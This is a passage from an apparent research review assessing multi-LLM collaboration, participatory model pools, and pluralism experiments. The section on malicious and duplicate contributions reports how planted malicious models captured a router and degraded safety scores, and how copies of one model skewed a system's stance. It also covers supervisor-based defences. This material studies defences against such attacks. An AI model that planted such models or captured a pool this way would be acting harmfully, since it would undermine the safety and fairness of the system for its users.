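They calculated this for 16 models with six methods on two datasets, and found no consistent correlation with how well each model did alone (r was below 0.18 throughout). If that holds up, leaderboards are a poor guide to choosing a pool. However, removing one model of 16 may change the score too little to measure well, and all 16 came from the top of the ranking, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Individual quality does seem to matter somewhat, since pools of the top-ranked models outperformed random pools of the same size in another of their tests.

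### Controlling for training and computing

The leading methods in the 32-model study train or search on practice data from the benchmarks, while Llama 3.1 405B was tested as released. Weight-level methods again merged copies of one model that imitate the contributed models, and those copies got further task training on 12,325 examples from the benchmarks' training sets.

In one of several extra comparisons, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on 10,751 task examples, adjusting added parameters equal to 0.15% of the model's size. It improved in four of the five subjects but stayed behind the best collaborative system in all five. They acknowledge that they did not match the number of examples, training steps or amount of computing, so a more thoroughly tuned Llama might close more of the gap.

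In another comparison, Llama 3.1 405B criticised and rewrote its answers, or reasoned for longer, until it used at least as much computing as the most compute-intensive of the top three methods, but it still did worse. The comparison left out a simple and strong alternative, sampling many answers from one model and taking a vote.

The most persuasive check compares the four weight-level methods with joint distillation, which trains one model on the pooled answers of all 32. All four methods beat the jointly trained model in every subject. Three of them had the advantage of using practice scores to guide the merging, but the fourth, DARE-TIES, weights all the models equally. Keeping the models' contributions separate until the merge therefore seems to preserve something that pooling their answers loses.

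The baselines are also old, because the researchers chose models from around 2024 to match the age of the contributed ones. When they added four newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, the best collaborative systems beat all four on five of the 15 tasks, and the newer models led on mathematics and other reasoning-heavy tasks. The comparison did not include the leading closed models of 2026, although three closed models served as judges. Feng and colleagues expect a pool of newer models to keep pace with frontier models, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

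### Sampling one strong model instead

Results from other groups suggest that a single model can provide much of the benefit of mixing models. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) passed the answers of several LLMs to further LLMs, which used them to write better ones. Their system, using only open models, scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

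Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether mixing different models was responsible for the system's score. They reran the system with six different models, and it scored 59.1%. When they instead used six answers from the strongest of those models and kept the same model to combine them, a version they call Self-MoA, it scored 65.7%.

They also tried 13 mixtures of three specialist models, in general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject, six samples from the right specialist beat every mixture, but choosing that specialist requires knowing the subject in advance. When they treated the three subjects as one task, the best mixture scored 60.04% and six samples from the best all-round model scored 59.69%. The combined task is closer to what a general-purpose assistant faces, but a gain of 0.35 points would hardly justify maintaining three models.

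Across Li and colleagues' experiments, both diversity and quality improved the result, with quality having the larger effect. After combining 30 samples from one model, they added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was of similar quality and fell by more than 1.5% when it was 5% worse, much as one would expect from the voting arithmetic.

In Feng's test with eight copies, by contrast, different models did better than copies of the best one. The results may differ because Li and colleagues only prompted their models, while three of the four methods in Feng's test also train the models or search for a good way to combine them. Diversity may be more valuable when a system can adapt its models to each other.

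### Shared errors and similar answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If models' errors keep converging as the models improve, combining the best ones will become less useful.

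*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors probably explain only part of the vote's low score, because the vote also gave the weakest models the same weight as the strongest.

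*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), co-written by Feng's adviser Tsvetkov, argued that different LLMs also give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, where there is no right answer. In its best-known example, many models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found no such collapse. They attribute much of the measured similarity to the models answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

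Feng uses data on the contributed models to answer the worry that the pool consists of near-copies. In a pool of eight, Feng and colleagues found that two different models gave matching answers to open-ended requests 42.4% of the time, while repeated answers from one model matched 56.7% of the time. Two other datasets showed the same pattern. This is good evidence against near-copies, but it is less reassuring about factual errors, because models that answer open-ended requests differently can still make the same factual errors.

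In the earlier MoCo experiments, a trained router did worse with the general models than with the specialists. Feng and colleagues suggested that this was the hivemind effect, with the general models giving answers that were too alike. But prompt routing and graph routing, a similar method, both gained more from the general models, which does not fit that explanation.

### Equal computing budgets and agent teams

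An agent is an LLM working on a task in a particular role, and a multi-agent system may use the same LLM for every role. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with teams given the same total budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before answering. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and a debating team 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were 42.6% and 42.0%. Teams did better when the budget was too small for useful reasoning, or when the researchers had corrupted most of the input.

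Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that agents' messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the text they are written from, which the single agent already has. This argument works for copies of one model. A different model can add information from its own training data, and the argument does not rule out this benefit, which is the one Feng seeks.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-analysed nine studies of multi-agent systems. Teams beat a single answer from one model in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model could sample several answers. Against sampled or budget-matched baselines, the teams were 4.2 points worse on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so that average is weak evidence about the whole field. In one of the nine, a single answer scored 67.0%, debate 71.5%, and a vote over five answers 74.7%,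 so debate would have looked like a success if it had been compared only with the single answer.

In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B made the errors considerably less correlated but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points. This was a small exploratory test with two small models, but it illustrates the difficulty of choosing between models' answers without knowing which model is right.

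The large agent teams of late 2026, such as Anthropic's, can consist of many copies of one developer's model working on different parts of a job. A company can build such a team without including anyone else's data, skills or models. The teams' successes are therefore evidence for using several agents, but not for using different models. As Tran and Kiela note, Anthropic's 2025 account of its own research system attributed much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems to extra computing.

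## Evidence on pluralism and open participation

Feng claims that many models together are better than a single model at reflecting people's differing values, an ability researchers call pluralism. Feng also claims that building AI from many parties' models spreads out power over it. Whether it does depends on who picks the models, who runs the system and who can leave. The two claims need different evidence because either could be true without the other. For example, one company could run a system that describes everyone's views accurately, while a system built by a thousand volunteers might give only the majority's view.

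### Modular Pluralism

In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), the founding experiment on values, Feng and colleagues had small "community models" advise a larger general LLM. They made six of them by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open model, on the partisan news and Reddit collections from the 2023 bias study. Each community model comments on the user's question, and the LLM uses the comments in one of three ways.

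To cover the range of reasonable views, the LLM summarises all the community models' comments in one answer. The test used Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of situations (such as taking down the website 4chan), each with a list of relevant values. The community models raised the share of listed values in the answers by 68.5% on average, but from a low base. ChatGPT with six community models covered only 29% of the values.

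To adopt a requested view, the LLM picks the comment that best fits the view and bases its answer on that comment. In one test, the system had to say whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. ChatGPT got 60.0% right alone, 65.9% with a prompt asking for diverse perspectives, and 73.0% with the community models. In another, the system had to predict how a group, such as people of one religion or income level, most often answered US survey questions from the OpinionQA dataset. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 53.1% to only 56.4% with the community models, and fell to 48.9% with the prompt for diverse perspectives.

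To match a population's distribution of views, the system has the LLM read each community's comment separately and give a probability for each possible answer. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population. For example, if the LLM gives "agree" a probability of 0.8 after one community's comment and 0.3 after another's, and the communities make up 60% and 40% of the population, the system's probability for "agree" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of surveys from many countries, this brought the system's distributions 14.9% closer to the real ones on average. On MoralChoice, where the ideal distribution puts all the probability on one answer in clear moral cases and splits it evenly in dilemmas, the improvement was 16.1%.

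The survey gains were largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), which is unsurprising given that the community models had learned from mostly American text. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Nigerian opinion grew from 0.260 with simple prompting to 0.296. But adding a single model trained on descriptions of African culture improved the match with Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, while the match with unrelated countries held steady. An Asian model had a similar effect for Japan and India (5.2%). This is the study's best evidence for a modular design, since it filled a gap without retraining the LLM, although one model represents a whole continent only crudely.

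The general LLM also still controls the final answer. On average, that answer reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and 33.8% of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied.

### Cultural knowledge and values in the 32-model study

Feng and colleagues returned to human diversity with newer tests in their 2026 study of 32 contributed models. CulturalBench covers everyday customs around the world, and many of its questions have more than one right answer. They also used Value Kaleidoscope again, this time to test how well models judge whether values support or oppose an action.

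| System | CulturalBench | Value Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority class | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Best contributed model alone | 61.6% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek V2 (236B parameters) | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| Multi-agent refinement | 67.5% | 58.7% |
| LLM Blender | 66.8% | 61.6% |
| Heterogeneous Swarms (searches for the best network of models) | 68.6% | 65.7% |
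| Model Swarms | 68.0% | 77.3% |

Feng and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.58% over large single models on Value Kaleidoscope and CulturalBench, compared with 17.15% on general tasks. They conclude that participation is especially good for representing diversity. However, the relative gain was 37.3% on Value Kaleidoscope and 5.9% on CulturalBench, so the conclusion depends mostly on one method's result on one dataset.

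That result may be largely due to tuning. On Value Kaleidoscope, the method that only prompts the models gained the least, while the one that searches for model parameters that score highly on practice questions gained the most. Scores also depend on the question format. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT alone scored 60.0% when "either" was a possible answer and 84.0% when it was not.

The third test, InfinityChat, consists of open-ended requests. A reward model scored Heterogeneous Swarms at 2.66 and Llama 3.1 405B at 0.51. On a separate measure of how varied the answers were, multi-agent refinement scored 0.062 and Llama scored 0.027, though varied answers are not necessarily representative.

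None of this evidence comes very close to showing that a system represents real people. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that CulturalBench can hide differences within countries, that a model generated the values in Value Kaleidoscope, and that the reward model has its own preferences. A high score on Value Kaleidoscope means that a system's answers match labels about questions such as how free speech bears on closing a website. A system can have this knowledge about values without representing anyone. The surveys in the 2024 study are better evidence because real people answered them, but nobody asked those people whether the system's answers represented them.

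It is also unclear why the contributed models would reflect their makers' values. A lab that trains a base model to do mathematics contributes a skill, but that training may add no information about the lab's country.

### Training one model to be pluralistic

The obvious alternative to multi-LLM collaboration is to train a single model for pluralism. Ordinary preference training rewards the answers raters like on average. If 70% of raters prefer blunt answers and 30% prefer gentle ones, a model can do best by always being blunt. To avoid this, developers can collect more varied preferences or change the goal of training. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 proposal by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, trains the model for the group it serves worst instead of for the average rater.

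*Modular Pluralism* objects that outsiders can't retrain closed models, and that retraining a model every time someone notices a missing community is expensive. These are good reasons for outsiders to use community models, but much weaker ones for OpenAI or Google, which retrain their models anyway.

The joint-distillation test is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches in 2026. The merged models beat one jointly trained model, but the test covered general subjects, and the single model was not trained for pluralism. A fairer test would train one model on many communities' answers and compare it with community models built from the same material, on surveys that none of the models had seen.

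### How 61 models joined

Feng's group calls its 2026 systems "participatory", meaning that independent parties trained and contributed the models. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Feng and colleagues approached 236 researchers and obtained 61 models. They used a form to request models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that the researchers had already released. Contributors named the model, described it in a sentence or two and ticked a box to consent. They received credit and a citation in return.

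Such a low barrier is useful because it draws on work that people have already done. But it also means that contributors participated only in a limited sense. They did not choose the tasks, the collaboration methods or the models that would work alongside theirs. Feng's group also left 29 of the 61 models out of the main systems.

Marin, an open lab that trains models from scratch, invites anyone to contribute architectures, training algorithms, datasets or evaluations, and documents its experiments publicly as they happen. The contributions all go into one model. Feng and colleagues compared their systems with Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and, in an exploratory test, with its 32-billion-parameter base model. Their systems beat the larger model on 9 of 15 tasks.

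Marin has since trained much larger models. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, announced a 67-billion-parameter model and put it nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that a 535-billion-parameter model finished pretraining on 5 November. So open development of a single model can reach a scale far beyond the contributed models, if someone pays for it. According to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Marin now has ten full-time staff and a foundation grant for computing, and staff members led the work on the model's design and data. Outsiders can watch and contribute, but a small team still directs most of the work.

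*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed for people who can't share their data. Each data owner gets a copy of the same public model, freezes it, and trains a new module beside it on private data. This teaches the module to work with the public model, and therefore with other owners' modules. Each module comes with a row of numbers for the router, which decides which modules process each token. Adding an owner means adding a module and its row, and removing both takes that owner's data out of the system completely.

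Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored 41% higher than the public model on average and 10.1% higher than earlier merging methods. The seven "private" datasets were stand-ins, such as news, code and Reddit posts, so the experiment shows that the method works but not that hospitals or publishers would join.

| | Feng's participatory systems | Marin | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | A finished model | Data, code, ideas or evaluations | A module trained on private data |
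| What it requires | Consent | Joining a shared project | A fixed architecture and public base model |
| Leaving | Easy with routing, but merged models need rebuilding | Requires retraining | Delete the module |

Feng and colleagues argue that being able to withdraw their models gives contributors leverage. With a router, the operator can remove a model by deleting it from the list. But contributors who leave a Model Swarms or Sparta Alignment system have to rely on the operator to rebuild the system without their model. These two methods ranked highest in the 32-model study, so contributors are least able to withdraw from the systems that performed best.

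### Whether the combined system serves its contributors

People may be more willing to contribute a model if the combined system does better than that model at its original task. Four contributors agreed to compare the two on the data they had used for their own research, making 25 comparisons each. They clearly favoured the combined system, though they had an interest in the result because the system included their models.

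Feng and colleagues then recruited 30 people with no connection to the models and showed them 75 pairs of answers, without saying where the answers came from. Of the 2,250 judgments, 70.8% favoured the combined system, 18.3% were ties and 10.9% favoured the contributor's model. The combined system's share was highest for creativity (74.4%) and lowest for user preferences (67.1%). The researchers left out mathematics because it needs expert judges.

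This is a convincing win on those 75 questions, but all 30 people judged the same pairs, so there is little evidence of how the result would change with other questions. All 30 had English as their primary language, so their judgments are also limited evidence about serving speakers of smaller languages.

More importantly, the blind test compared the combined system with a contributor's own small model, whereas a researcher deciding what to use in late 2026 would compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The test supports the claim that contributors get back something better than they put in, but it doesn't show whether they would choose to use it.

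### Malicious and duplicate contributions

A system that accepts models from strangers will sometimes accept bad ones. Feng and colleagues replaced two of eight models with deliberately malicious ones. Prompt routing's score on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should not fulfil, fell from 0.470 to 0.129, a relative loss of 73%. Its score on science questions fell from 0.858 to 0.457. The router had sent 82–93% of the questions to a malicious model. Multi-agent refinement and LLM Blender, which draw on several models' answers, showed no comparable drop.

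*Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which Feng co-wrote, measured the damage one malicious model does in a group of six and tested two kinds of defence. Scores fell by an average of 7.94% on safety and 7.12% on reasoning across many combinations of malicious model and collaboration method. The better defence uses an outside supervisor model to score each member's answers and disable the members that do worst. The other relies on the members themselves, for instance by having them vote on which models look suspicious.

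The defences "recovered" 95.31% of the original performance on average. This figure compares the final score with the original one and does not measure how much of the damage was undone. In one case, a router's safety score fell from 0.568 to 0.368 and a supervisor brought it back to 0.541. That final score is 95% of the original, but the supervisor reversed 87% of the loss. Even without a defence, the score was 65% of the original. Safety was the hardest area, averaging 89.2% with a worst case of about 75%. Yang and colleagues did not test the defences on logit- or weight-level methods.

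A supervisor is also a central authority. If it disables the models with the lowest scores, it could remove an unusual community's model along with the malicious ones, because a reward model may also give unusual answers low scores. Someone has to decide which low-scoring models are malicious. *Modular Pluralism* raises a similar problem with hateful groups that want their own representation.

Another danger is that one party floods the pool with copies of its model. Feng and colleagues filled an eight-model pool with an increasing number of copies of one model and measured the system's stance on value-laden questions, on a scale from −2 to 2. They defined

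skew = (new stance − original stance) / (copied model's stance − original stance)

A skew of 0 means the system's position did not move, and 1 means it entirely adopted the copied model's position. Prompt routing reached a skew of 1.00 with just one copy in the pool. LLM Blender, which had withstood malicious models, also reached 1.00 with one copy and again with four or more.

Feng and colleagues conclude that deeper integration resists this better, but the evidence is weak. Model Swarms had a skew of 0.60 with one copy, which is a lot of influence for one model in eight, and 0.40 with four copies. Multi-agent refinement swung from 0.67 to −1.00 and back. Much of this could be noise, because the underlying stances differed by only a few tenths of a point. Limiting each party to one model would not solve the problem if one copy can capture a router.

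### Who would hold the power

The authors acknowledge that they have not democratised anything yet. They assembled and ran the systems centrally, and say their work does not implement collective governance. The position paper criticises the teams behind leading models for being full of researchers with advanced degrees, but so far the participants in Feng's alternative are academic AI labs.

The contributed models also depend heavily on a few companies. Of the 61, 47 build on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or Meta's Llama 3.1. Feng and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the shortage of good open base models, but their form also asked for models adapted from "a major open industry model". The weight-level methods merge imitation copies that are all Qwen models, so the winning Model Swarms system is built entirely from Qwen models. If Alibaba and Meta stopped releasing open models, contributors could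 keep using the old ones but would have no say over what replaced them.

In a small follow-up, Feng and colleagues combined four models from other kinds of contributors, including a non-profit institute and two multilingual projects. Sparta Alignment beat the best of the four models on tasks that included several languages and cultures. The researchers call this a feasibility test because they had no matched pool of models without such contributors.

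Most people cannot train a model. Feng proposes letting them contribute comments in plain language, which tools would turn into a specialised model. Early versions of such tools exist, but the 2026 experiments did not include any contributions of this kind. Whoever turns the comments into a model could also change their meaning.

For shared decisions, Feng and colleagues suggest having each contributed model rank the options and then adding up the rankings. With three options, a first place might earn two points, a second place one and a last place none. They have not tried this either. It would give people a say only if each model's ranking reflected its contributors' wishes, and there is no obvious reason to expect that of a model trained to solve equations.

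The remaining proposal is to pay contributors by how much they add, measured by the Shapley value. This is the average amount a model adds across every order in which the models could have joined. Suppose model A alone earns 60, model B alone earns 50, and the two together earn 70. A adds 60 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so it receives the average, 40. B adds 50 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so it receives 30.

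Nobody has tested this payment scheme on a participatory system, and it has two practical problems. An exact calculation for 32 models would require valuing more than four billion pools, so an operator would have to estimate the payments. The scheme also rewards duplicates. If A's owner submits an identical copy under another name, the total is still 70, but it is now split three ways, at 23.3 per model. The owner's income rises from 40 to 46.7 at the expense of B's owner, so the operator would need to know who owns each model before paying anyone.
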